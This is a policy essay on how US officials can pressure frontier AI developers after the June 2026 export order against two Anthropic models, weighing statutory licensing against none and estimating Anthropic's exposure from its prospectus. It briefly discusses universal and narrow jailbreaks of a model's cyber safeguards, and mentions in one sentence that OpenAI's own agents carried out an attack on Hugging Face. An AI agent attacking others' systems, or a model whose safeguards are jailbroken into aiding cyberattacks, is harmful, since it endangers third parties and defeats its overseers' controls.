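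Justice Harlan, dissenting, thought that any distributor or publisher who disagreed with the commission could have sued or waited to be prosecuted, and noted that these were substantial businesses with competent lawyers. Frontier developers are far larger, and Anthropic did sue. But the majority had pointed out that a distributor who loses a few titles rarely loses enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. A developer may likewise sue over a billion-dollar loss but give way on many smaller matters.

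The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the problem in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, allegedly told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The chairman of Lockton, which administered policies for the National Rifle Association (NRA), allegedly said his firm was cutting ties to avoid losing its licence. The justices had to assume at that stage that these claims were true. On that basis, they held unanimously that the NRA had a valid First Amendment claim, whether Lloyd's saw the offer as a threat or as an inducement.

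Threats and inducements also have the same effect in the formula. An official can widen the gap between p1 and p0 by promising leniency to a company that concedes, without threatening one that refuses. In the example above, cutting p0 from 5% to zero raises the largest worthwhile concession from $200 million to $250 million.

Concern about this kind of pressure crosses party lines. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)* notes, the American Civil Liberties Union represented the NRA. The Biden administration's lawyers also asked the Court to set aside the ruling in Vullo's favour. *Vullo and the Dangers of Government Coercion Over Speech* (Sperry and Lehmann, 2024), published on the pro-market blog Truth on the Market, warned that officials can use even valid regulatory authority to coerce private companies.

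The two rulings would protect AI developers only in part, because they concern pressure on speech. Justice Jackson wrote separately in the NRA case that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. A developer that cuts its price for an agency or hires a favoured lobbyist therefore has no obvious claim. Officials may also lawfully try to persuade a company, and the Congressional Research Service notes that courts often must examine all the circumstances to tell persuasion from coercion. The 1963 ruling left room for talks that genuinely aim to help a business comply with the law, and a well-run pre-release review might qualify. A developer that gives way because it guesses what officials want is in the weakest position, since it has no letter or phone call to show a judge.

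### The argument applied to AI

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who leads the left-leaning think tank's technology policy work, calls the June export order "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". He believes it influenced OpenAI, which two weeks later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request. He also imagines a president who holds back one company's model while a competitor, perhaps one the president's family has invested in, releases its own.

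Conner accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. But he objects that this administration acts in secret and has a history of retaliation, so it has not earned the benefit of the doubt. EFF, concerned with civil liberties, takes a similar view. It argues that the sanctions on Anthropic were a warning to other companies to follow the government's wishes or face the same treatment, and it considers export controls especially open to abuse when officials impose them without clear and fair standards. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), sees a pattern in which the administration increased the pressure each time Anthropic declined a request, which in the formula means that p1 rises with every refusal.

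Michael Aaron Cody is just as critical of the June order, but in Foreign Policy in Focus he writes that the evidence does not establish retaliation, or even coordination between the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. The capture argument can hold without either. A rival acts on its own estimates of p1 and p0, and an unexplained order may raise its estimate of p1 even if officials had a good reason for issuing it. If officials published the reason, rivals could see whether it applied to them.

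According to Conner, experts across the political spectrum describe the new arrangement as de facto licensing. Some people who feared this kind of power under a Democratic president have been less troubled by it under Trump. Masnick (2026) observes that venture capitalists who had warned that Biden wanted to shut down powerful models cheered when Trump's administration restricted two of them.

### The government's need for developers

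The government also depends on developers, as the Pentagon's continued use of Claude in the Iran war showed. If it wants American companies to lead the world in AI, it works against that goal when it takes one of their best models off the market. If a punishment would hurt the officials who impose it too, they have a reason to hesitate, and p1 is lower. The early end of the June order gives this objection some support. Cody thinks it showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while comparable models remained on sale.

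Yet comparable models also make any one developer easier to punish. If GPT-5.5 could do much of what Fable 5 did, the government lost little by removing Fable 5, though it also gained little security. North and Weingast describe medieval states that mostly honoured their debts until a second, more plentiful source of money appeared. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight technology companies, including xAI and Google but not Anthropic, on its classified systems.

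Developers might resist more successfully if they all refused together, but each can profit when a rival refuses alone. According to Conner, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic.

Officials may also care less about the future than the government as a whole should. North and Weingast found that rulers were most tempted to break agreements during major wars, when survival mattered more than the next loan. A cabinet secretary who expects to leave office in two years faces a milder form of this temptation, because later officials would bear most of the harm from a weaker AI industry. Mutual dependence therefore best protects a developer whose model has no close substitute, and only while that remains true.

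### The benefits of closeness

A developer may not mind depending on officials who like it, because it could win contracts, hear early about new rules and perhaps get its models through review faster. Companies in other industries regard such ties as normal. The rocket company SpaceX told prospective investors that strong relationships with government agencies were critical to it, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*.

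But favours give a developer another reason to concede. Suppose that pleasing officials also raises its chance of winning a contract that would bring $500 million in profit by 30 percentage points. That adds $150 million to the $200 million in the first example, so the developer would now concede up to $350 million. This is still developer capture, even if the company makes money from it. The harm falls on rivals and on members of the public who would have benefited from the restriction the developer dropped or the criticism it withheld.

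Official favour can also lose its value quickly. James I raised £90,000 by 1614 from selling the title of baronet at £1,095, with a promise to sell only a fixed number. He then sold more than he had promised, and by 1622 he had cut the price to £220. Later in the century, James II shut his opponents out of Parliament and then turned on his own supporters. A developer that has given up customers or staff to please an administration could have fewer allies if the administration changes its mind.

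Developers sometimes benefit from defying the government, which counts against the capture argument. Harris and Cho note that the government's actions made contractors cautious about Anthropic but also led to a surge in public use of Claude. When customers reward a company for standing firm, conceding becomes more expensive, and C may rise above what the threat is worth. But customers can only respond this way if they hear about the dispute. If a developer quietly softens a policy to avoid trouble, they may never learn that officials wanted the change.

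## The case for permission set by statute, and the case for none

Critics who agree that unexplained decisions make developers compliant disagree about the remedy. Some want Congress to pass a law that explicitly lets the government block dangerous models and specifies when officials may do so. Others would let developers release models without asking permission, because officials who can withhold permission can also use it to bargain.

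### A power to block, with legal limits

On 12 June, the day it lost its two models, Anthropic said in a statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the export order did not follow those principles.

A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of a model's cyber capabilities, while a narrow one works only in particular circumstances. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 and that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow ones. It argued that new releases would nearly stop if officials withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its point about standards holds even if the company misjudged this flaw. Developers would know what to test for if there were a published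 rule against universal jailbreaks.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a fuller case two days earlier in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds, with protection against political favouritism. In 2025 Anthropic had supported only disclosure rules. Amodei says a law passed while the dangers were still unclear would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thinks Mythos has now made the dangers clear enough to legislate.

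OpenAI's request is less specific about permission. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, calls for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do, covering only the handful of companies at the frontier. He wants common tests, independent assessment and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He does not ask for a licence, but an official who enforced a standard for stopping would hold much of the power of a licensing officer. Lehane argues that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, since the companies now largely write their own.

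Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider letting the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. He warns that without such limits, officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. Third Way, a centrist think tank, goes further and would make vetting compulsory, with no public release for a model that fails. It also notes that the government's testing centre has a budget of $15 million, too little to assess models reliably. A new law would not help much if the centre stayed that small.

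### How old laws fill the gap

An official who sees a danger that no law was written for will look for a law that Congress wrote for something else. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*, which is otherwise hostile to the company, points out that export controls were used in June to take an American model away from Americans at home. Export officials normally consider who will receive a technology and in which country. That work gives them no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a model comes off the market, or what repair is enough to bring it back.

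The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published two weeks after the order, said the administration itself did not seem to know which safety practices would satisfy it.

A court may also reject a stretched reading of a statute. Under the major questions doctrine, American judges expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a licensing system for models would need new legislation for this reason. Anthropic, however, got its models back through private talks with the White House.

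Even some opponents of licensing see an advantage in a statute. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (2026), rejects approval on the model of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He expects it to bring politicisation and regulatory capture. Yet he considers the present arrangement "somehow worse than a formal licensing process", because a process set by Congress would at least require public reasons and allow criticism and appeal. He asks Congress for a regime with clear parameters that apply only to significant risks.

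### Rules for companies instead of models

A law could also regulate frontier developers without requiring approval for each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose applying the law to large AI companies, for example those whose annual spending on AI research and development exceeds a set amount. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their risky products change too quickly for rules about each one. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so the regulator would have few companies to oversee.

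Their case against covering models starts with a California bill, SB 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In September 2024, the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from reasoning longer before it answered. A far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Counting the operations is also difficult. A regulator must decide whether to include the computing that generated artificial training data, and whether to count a training run twice if it crashed and restarted. These decisions could determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. A company's total spending is easier to check, though accountants could still disagree about what counts as research.

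Regulating the company also covers conduct that a decision about release would miss, such as how it guards its technical secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff. In an interview reproduced by Encode, an AI policy group, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. She adds that barriers to release would lengthen the period when only the companies have the models. OpenAI's own agents, rather than its customers, carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, so a ban on releasing the model to the public would not have stopped it.

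But Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal leaves open whether developers should need permission. They take no position on what the covered companies must do, and say their approach is compatible with strict duties or light ones. Congress could adopt their threshold and require companies that meet it to hold a licence, just as a bank is regulated as a company and still needs a charter before it opens.

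Dean Ball opposes most AI regulation for a separate reason. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he fears "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". He helped write the White House's AI Action Plan and has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

Anthropic has moved some way towards his view of coverage. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These would probably be much the same companies as Lehane's "handful" of laboratories. The remaining disagreement is over whether an official may stop one of these companies from releasing a model.

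### The case against asking permission

Castro (2026) argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that once a release needs permission, "technical decisions inevitably become political ones", and developers would divert effort from their models to their standing with officials. He would rather the government fund voluntary testing and fix the insecure software that attackers already exploit. Lyons (2026) also expects, in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, that mandatory vetting would add little security while harming innovation and competition.

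Castro notes that the FAA's safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while developers often produce a new model within months. This is awkward for Amodei, who chose the FAA as his example and complains in the same essay that drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline. A model review need not take nearly that long, but if a model would otherwise sell for twelve months before a better one replaced it, even a three-month review would take away a quarter of its commercial life.

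The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries about what officials would ask for in return for approval. It argues that their first conditions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict speech. It cites China, where a registration process turned into a licence and the government can now veto AI products. The comparison is imperfect, because an American company can challenge officials in an independent court. But China's example does show that registration can become licensing, which should also trouble people who prefer registration and disclosure.

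### Permission and free speech

In American law, a prior restraint is a requirement to get the government's permission before saying or publishing something. Courts are much more suspicious of it than of punishment afterwards, since a censor can suppress lawful speech before anyone hears it. Castro believes that releasing an AI model is more like publishing than like selling medicine, and that the government should therefore punish unlawful uses rather than restrict release.

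The closest precedent is a challenge to the encryption controls that Emil Michael cited in defence of the administration. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project, and export rules required him to get a licence before publishing it. He argued that he was not free to teach his own algorithm or discuss it at conferences. A federal trial court agreed that software could be speech. Mark and Scher explain that the appeals court, however, did not extend that protection to object code, the version that instructs a machine rather than a human reader. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

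Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the numbers that training produces. They think it also protects text that people create with a model. They still expect courts to uphold a licensing system if its standards are clear, its decisions are prompt and a judge can review refusals. They are more doubtful about classifying AI research as secret, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. These are forecasts, because the law is unsettled. FIRE, a free-speech group, notes that judges in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI are already being asked whether a chatbot's output is speech at all.

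The constitutional objection therefore depends heavily on what officials try to control. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argues that most current proposals to restrict what AI may say would fail strict scrutiny, the test that requires a compelling purpose and narrow means. Its examples include bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI. A rule against releasing a model that writes working attack code for anyone who asks is easier to defend. The risk is that officials could use a single approval to impose both kinds of restriction. Conner imagines officials secretly demanding changes to a model's political content before they approve it, and a developer close to launch might agree without challenging the demand in court.

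### Open models and established companies

Large companies can more easily pay for lawyers and testers and withstand a long wait. Critics have suspected them of wanting regulation for that reason at least since Sam Altman supported AI licences before a Senate committee. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* replied that supporting licences was easy for the head of a company that already had billions in backing. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who raised similar doubts in August, when OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law.

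A high spending threshold would spare most small developers. It would do less for a large company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 relied on monitoring its users and keeping their data for 30 days, and one remedy in its framework is an order to restrict access to a model already in use. A developer that has published the weights cannot monitor everyone who runs the model, keep their data or restrict their access. If regulators treated these safeguards as the normal standard, open developers would fail regardless of how dangerous their models were. Lehane says frontier policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and OpenAI has signed an open letter supporting open models.

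A developer cannot recall an open model once it is released, so if the model could help a novice build a biological weapon, a review before release would be the last chance to stop it. The incumbency argument is a good reason to exempt weak models and small companies from the law, but not to exempt a model that tests show to be dangerous.

### What each remedy leaves in place

A licensing statute would still leave officials considerable discretion if it let them act on a standard as vague as "unreasonable risk". Anthropic's framework tries to avoid this by letting an agency act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. But the listed violations include an evaluation finding a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and the use of an evaluator who was not sufficiently qualified. Someone must judge what is significant and who is qualified. The framework moves some of that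 judgment from the agency to the evaluators, but officials could still influence it by deciding which evaluators qualify.

Licensing would also make government intervention routine. The government used export law against one developer in June, but under a licensing statute every covered developer would need approval before each major release. If the standards were vague, officials would have more opportunities to ask for concessions than they do now.

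Even if no licence is created, the government keeps its existing powers. In May, Castro warned that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have gone very differently if the government could hold up all of the company's releases. A month later, the government forced two of them off the market without any licensing law. Voluntary schemes can also put pressure on developers. A Cato Institute commentary on another proposal warns that voluntary standards may become effectively mandatory once government buyers and courts begin to rely on them.

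Unless Congress made the new process the only route, a licensing law would leave the old powers in place, and officials who lost under it could still turn to export controls. Conner addresses this by asking for disclosure and court review "regardless of the authority used". Opponents of licensing could support that part of his proposal alone, since emergency powers can be limited without a permission system.

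### Evidence that would count against each side

The United States has no statutory licence for AI yet, so supporters of one argue largely from aircraft and drugs. If Congress created one, the time each model spent in review would help show whether the statute restrained officials. Long delays for a developer in political trouble, alongside quick approval for rivals with similar models and safeguards, would be strong evidence that it had not. So would an export order against a model that had just passed the statutory review. Elly Rostoum of CEPA expects Chinese systems with fewer safeguards to match Fable 5 within months. If attackers switched to those, holding back American models would improve security much less than supporters suppose.

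The June order already counts against the opponents' case. They can reply that officials misused export law and that Congress should narrow it, but then they too would need to pass a statute. Their position would be harder to defend if a developer declined to wait for a review and publicly released a model that caused serious harm a competent review would have caught. An accident inside a company would not count against them in the same way, since a release licence would not have prevented it, but it would strengthen the case for regulating the company's conduct.

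## How much a developer stands to lose

Supporters and opponents of licensing both assume that officials can do serious harm to a developer that displeases them. Anthropic's share prospectus, made public on 26 October 2026, has enough figures for a rough check of this. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which draws on the amended version of 2 November. The $200 million Pentagon contract equals about 1.2% of that quarter's revenue. The June export order lasted 18 days, and 18 days of that quarter's revenue is about $3.3 billion.

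The second figure is an upper limit, because Anthropic kept selling its other models in June. Even so, the gap suggests that a developer can withstand losing a government customer far more easily than losing permission to sell.

### What the prospectus warns of

Anthropic says in its IPO filing that its policy advocacy could leave it "disproportionately or selectively targeted by particular governmental bodies". The dangers it names include investigations, enforcement actions, licensing restrictions and visa measures, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, adds worse treatment in government contracts and enforcement that similar rivals might escape. According to the Italian report *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026), the company told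 investors that all this could affect which models it releases, where it operates, whom it serves and whether its partners stay.

A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that the harm has happened or will happen. Companies going public commonly give a long list of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They also have a legal reason to do so, because investors who lose money will find it harder to sue over a risk the company disclosed.

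Some of the warnings rest on events that have already happened, such as the supply-chain designations and the June order. Others, including the one about visas, are predictions. Even on the dispute with the Pentagon, the filing only forecasts that Anthropic "may experience material revenue losses". Stanciuc reports that, despite these risks, the company expects to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

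Officials could reach Anthropic's business in seven main ways.

| Lever | Size for Anthropic | Speed | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contracts | Under 2% of revenue | New orders can stop at once; removal takes months | Commercial customers |
| Contractors' use | Unknown; the five largest customers of all kinds bring about 25% of revenue | Customers may react on the day of an announcement | Other customers; contractors' work outside the ban |
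| Foreign customers | An order about foreigners can stop all sales of a model | Hours | Older models; nationality checks, once they exist |
| Foreign-national staff | 219 approvals for one type of visa in six years | Weeks or months for visas, hours for an export order | Citizens and permanent residents |
| Chips and computing | About $895.4 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing | 90 days' notice on one large contract, mostly slower | Several competing suppliers |
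| Electricity | Several gigawatts of planned supply | Years | Sites in other states |
| Government testing | Unknown | Up to 30 days for each model | Private testers and Britain's AI Security Institute |

### Public contracts and contractors

Government contracts bring in under 2% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Financial Express. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that an earlier version of the prospectus, seen by Reuters, put the share below 1%. With revenue of about $35 billion over the twelve months to September, even the higher figure amounts to less than $700 million a year. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters alone, so new commercial customers could cover the loss of government contracts many times over.

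The government can also find substitutes. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Defense Department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The department described the change as ending its reliance on a single provider. Once the move is complete, the department will have no more business to withdraw from Anthropic, and Anthropic will have less to offer it in a negotiation.

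Private companies that work for the government are worth much more to Anthropic than its Pentagon contract. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, though none accounted for more than 10%. If those five had spent a tenth less, Anthropic would have lost about $830 million, four times the value of the Pentagon contract.

The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* attributes about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue to two clients, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. If that is right, two of Anthropic's most valuable customers are large government contractors. They could lawfully keep using Claude outside the covered work, but a contractor has to keep covered work separate from other work and prove it. Some may decide that dropping Claude altogether is simpler. According to Nolan (2026),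 in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the prospectus warns that customers may delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra contractual protection.

Sales figures show no mass departure of customers. Revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter, straight after the March designations, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari*. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. These figures don't prove that the designations cost the company nothing, since revenue might have grown faster without them and one of the two was under a court injunction for part of that time. But they make it hard to argue that the designations alone could bring the company down.

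### Foreign customers and suspended models

An export order can cost a developer its domestic sales as well as its foreign ones. Anthropic lost all sales of the two models in June because it could not screen out foreigners. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investors' newsletter, explains why screening was difficult. The internet address on a request suggests where it came from, but does not show the user's citizenship. At a firm with 40,000 staff, an identity check on the account shows who signed the contract, but not who is using the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to Fable 5, so Anthropic would have needed their help to screen users.

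A developer that built such checks in advance could confine the damage from a similar order to its foreign users. This would reduce the government's leverage somewhat, but the developer would have to ask every customer's employees for proof of nationality.

The two suspended models' share of revenue is not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate what the order cost. The $3.3 billion figure is also based on the wrong quarter. The order fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue was $11.56 billion. At that rate, 18 days of revenue from all its products comes to about $2.3 billion.

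If the two models would have earned 30% of revenue, and half of that spending moved to other Claude models during the suspension, the loss would have been about $340 million. If they would have earned 60% and none of the spending moved, it would have been about $1.4 billion. These shares are invented, but either loss would be larger than the whole Pentagon contract. Under the first set of assumptions, a suspension lasting all of the third quarter would have cost about $2.5 billion.

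Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter. The government's order may have contributed, but the quarterly totals can't separate its effect from those of other possible causes. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, objected to how long it kept Fable's data and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also notes claims that demand dips in the summer.

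### Foreign staff

Anthropic's prospectus warns of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026), the prospectus identifies no completed action and gives no number of employees at risk.

The best available figure is for the H-1B visa, which American employers use to hire foreign professionals in specialised occupations. Hindustan Times, citing Newsweek, reports that Anthropic had 219 approved H-1B beneficiaries between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That looks small beside the company's roughly 5,300 employees at the end of September, but it excludes employees on other visas, and it may include people who have since left or become permanent residents. The harm would also depend on which employees the company lost, which the figure doesn't show. Losing the few researchers who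 understand a training method could delay a model by months, which would do more harm than losing 50 salespeople.

The danger for Anthropic is that the government will refuse or delay its H-1B petitions, which the company cannot prevent by paying. It can afford the fees. The administration charges $100,000 for certain new petitions and has extended the measure to September 2027. Paying that for all 219 people would have cost Anthropic $21.9 million, or about three hours of its third-quarter revenue. The charge would be a much heavier burden for a small laboratory.

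The government can also use visa decisions to put pressure on individuals. The State Department now tells H-1B applicants to make their social media profiles public so that officials can look for security and safety concerns. A foreign researcher may therefore hesitate to criticise the government online, even if officials never penalise anyone for it.

Anthropic could recruit more citizens and permanent residents, or place foreign researchers in offices abroad. But if its models were controlled technology, sharing them with those offices could require export licences. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, so automation could make up for some lost staff. People still have to choose what to build and judge whether it works, and those are the employees a rival would most like to hire.

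The government can remove foreign employees from their work much faster through export law than through immigration law, because an order like June's applies to them the day it arrives. But a developer doesn't always lose staff when it quarrels with officials. Semafor reported in June that most of Anthropic's conflicts with the White House had improved its standing with the engineers it wanted to recruit. If those engineers joined because the company refused to give way, it might lose some of them by making a concession.

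### Chips, computing and electricity

Anthropic's largest bills are for computing. As of 30 September, it had committed to purchases and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is more than thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Mowshowitz, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of an earlier draft, lists commitments of $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's and $31 billion for Microsoft's, payable "regardless of actual usage".

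These contracts make any suspension more expensive, because Anthropic must keep paying while it lasts. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, or about $3.4 billion every 18 days. Anthropic could use some of the idle machines to run other models or train new ones, so not all of the money would be wasted.

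Officials have less direct control over computing hardware, since export licences apply only to chips that go abroad. The prospectus also cites the risk of relying on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. But American officials could not control a blockade or an earthquake there, and either would also hurt Anthropic's rivals.

Officials could instead put pressure on Anthropic through its suppliers. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus records a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, and which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If officials made clear that they disliked the contract, SpaceX would have a reason to cancel it, because its own business depends on good relations with government agencies. If it did, Anthropic would have three months to replace a large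 amount of capacity while competing with richer companies. No report suggests that officials have tried this.

An official who cut off Anthropic's computing would also antagonise much of the American technology industry, because the suppliers have good reasons to resist. SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year. Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public offering.

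A government would take longer to deny a developer electricity, and the developer would take longer to replace it. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts Anthropic's agreements at up to 5 gigawatts with Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts with Google and Broadcom. Cape Fear Advisors cites a twenty-year lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, which the landlord is due to deliver in 2027 and 2028. Refusing a grid connection or a building permit would matter most for capacity that has not yet been built.

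The threat to data centres comes mainly from voters and local officials. By August, candidates from both parties had spent more than $35 million on advertisements against data centres, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*. Nearly 8% of video campaign advertisements mentioned data centres, up from 1% a year earlier. In Texas, Democratic candidates promised to work towards repealing a tax break for large data centres, and one wanted to let towns reject them.

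Such measures would raise costs for every developer that uses the sites, so they are poorly suited to punishing a single company, particularly one that rents from landlords who also serve its rivals. An export order would be a better way for an official to discipline Anthropic, though a governor could still bargain over one large site. A lost site would also be hard to replace quickly. Newsbeast, a Greek outlet relaying Politico, reports that Anthropic warns its other facilities might not be able to make up for the failure of a large one.

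### Government testing

The prospectus lists the White House's pre-release framework among its political risks, according to Stanciuc, but the press accounts do not estimate its cost. That cost depends on how long a review delays a release and how much more the new model would have earned than the old one. If a new model would have raised third-quarter revenue by 10%, a 30-day delay would have cost Anthropic about $550 million. If officials delayed every developer equally, customers would have no better model to switch to, and much of that spending might arrive a month later. If they delayed only one developer, that spending could move permanently to a rival.

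Private testers can replace much of the technical work, but not the government's specialist knowledge or the reassurance to customers that officials have seen the model and not objected. A developer could lose both if an agency stopped answering its emails, even if the government issued no order.

### Whether a loss would force a concession

Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost twice what it must pay on its commitments over the following year. In November it sold shares, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports expected proceeds of about $79.4 billion. A company with that much money can survive a suspension of 18 days or several months. It was under more pressure in June, because it was preparing the share sale while one of its main products was off the market.

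A long suspension would be more serious. Anthropic's management says the company must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. If the $895.4 billion were spread evenly over ten years, payments would be about $90 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue was running at about $68 billion a year. Anthropic therefore depends on future sales, and customers who doubt that its best models will stay available may sign long contracts with a competitor.

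Officials can also hurt the people who run Anthropic through its share price. At the offer price, investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options. A 1% fall would erase $15 billion, 75 times the value of the Pentagon contract. Most existing holders cannot sell all their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders are locked in for up to a year, so they could lose a great deal of money if an unexplained letter from Commerce lowered the price.

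Outside shareholders cannot force a concession by voting, because the seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes and a trust elects four of the seven directors. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote on the day of the listing, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." This was only a promise, and he made it when the shares had opened 34% above the offer price. But investors had read the political warnings and still bought shares in the largest public offering on record, which suggests that they expected the company to cope.

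The figures suggest that the government has enough power to influence a rich developer but not enough to guarantee its obedience. They measure the possible loss in the concession formula, but not how likely officials are to impose it. They also cover only money, and Anthropic's founders evidently valued their two limits on military use above a $200 million contract.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

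OpenAI is the closest comparison because it also makes its money by selling access to models, so an order against its best model would interrupt sales in much the same way. Its exposure is harder to measure because it filed its listing papers confidentially in June, with the aim of going public in 2027, according to Income Magazine. That timetable could put OpenAI where Anthropic was this summer, with a share sale ahead and eager to avoid surprises.

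Google probably stands to lose the least from the suspension of a single model. Its parent, Alphabet, earns most of its revenue from advertising, designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres. If officials suspended its strongest model, it could still pay its staff and use its machines for other work. Meta also relies on advertising and could absorb a suspension for similar reasons. Both companies are still vulnerable to government pressure, because officials can target any of their many businesses. Google's size, for instance, exposes it to antitrust cases, and Anthropic's prospectus says that Anthropic's deals with Google and other suppliers could draw antitrust scrutiny.

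xAI belongs to SpaceX, whose rockets and satellites give it other income but also tie it closely to public contracts. A threat to those contracts would carry much more weight with SpaceX than it did with Anthropic. xAI's owner therefore has more to lose from a quarrel with the Pentagon, even though an order against xAI's models might do the group less damage than a similar order did to Anthropic.

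A developer can also lower its risk by staying on good terms with officials. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that most technology chief executives were already doing so in 2025, while White House staff complained about Anthropic's lobbying and its hiring of former Biden officials. The companies that sought favour may now be less likely to be punished, but they would have just as much to lose if they fell out of favour, because the government still has power over their customers, chips and foreign researchers.

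## The June 2026 export order and the release reviews that followed

An order that stops a developer selling its best models is one of the most costly things officials can do to it, judging by the figures in Anthropic's prospectus. The Commerce Department issued such an order on 12 June 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a model because officials asked it to. No American statute requires a licence to release an AI model, but critics say officials now have a licensing power in effect, because a developer that releases a model without their approval risks having to withdraw it.

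### From launch to withdrawal

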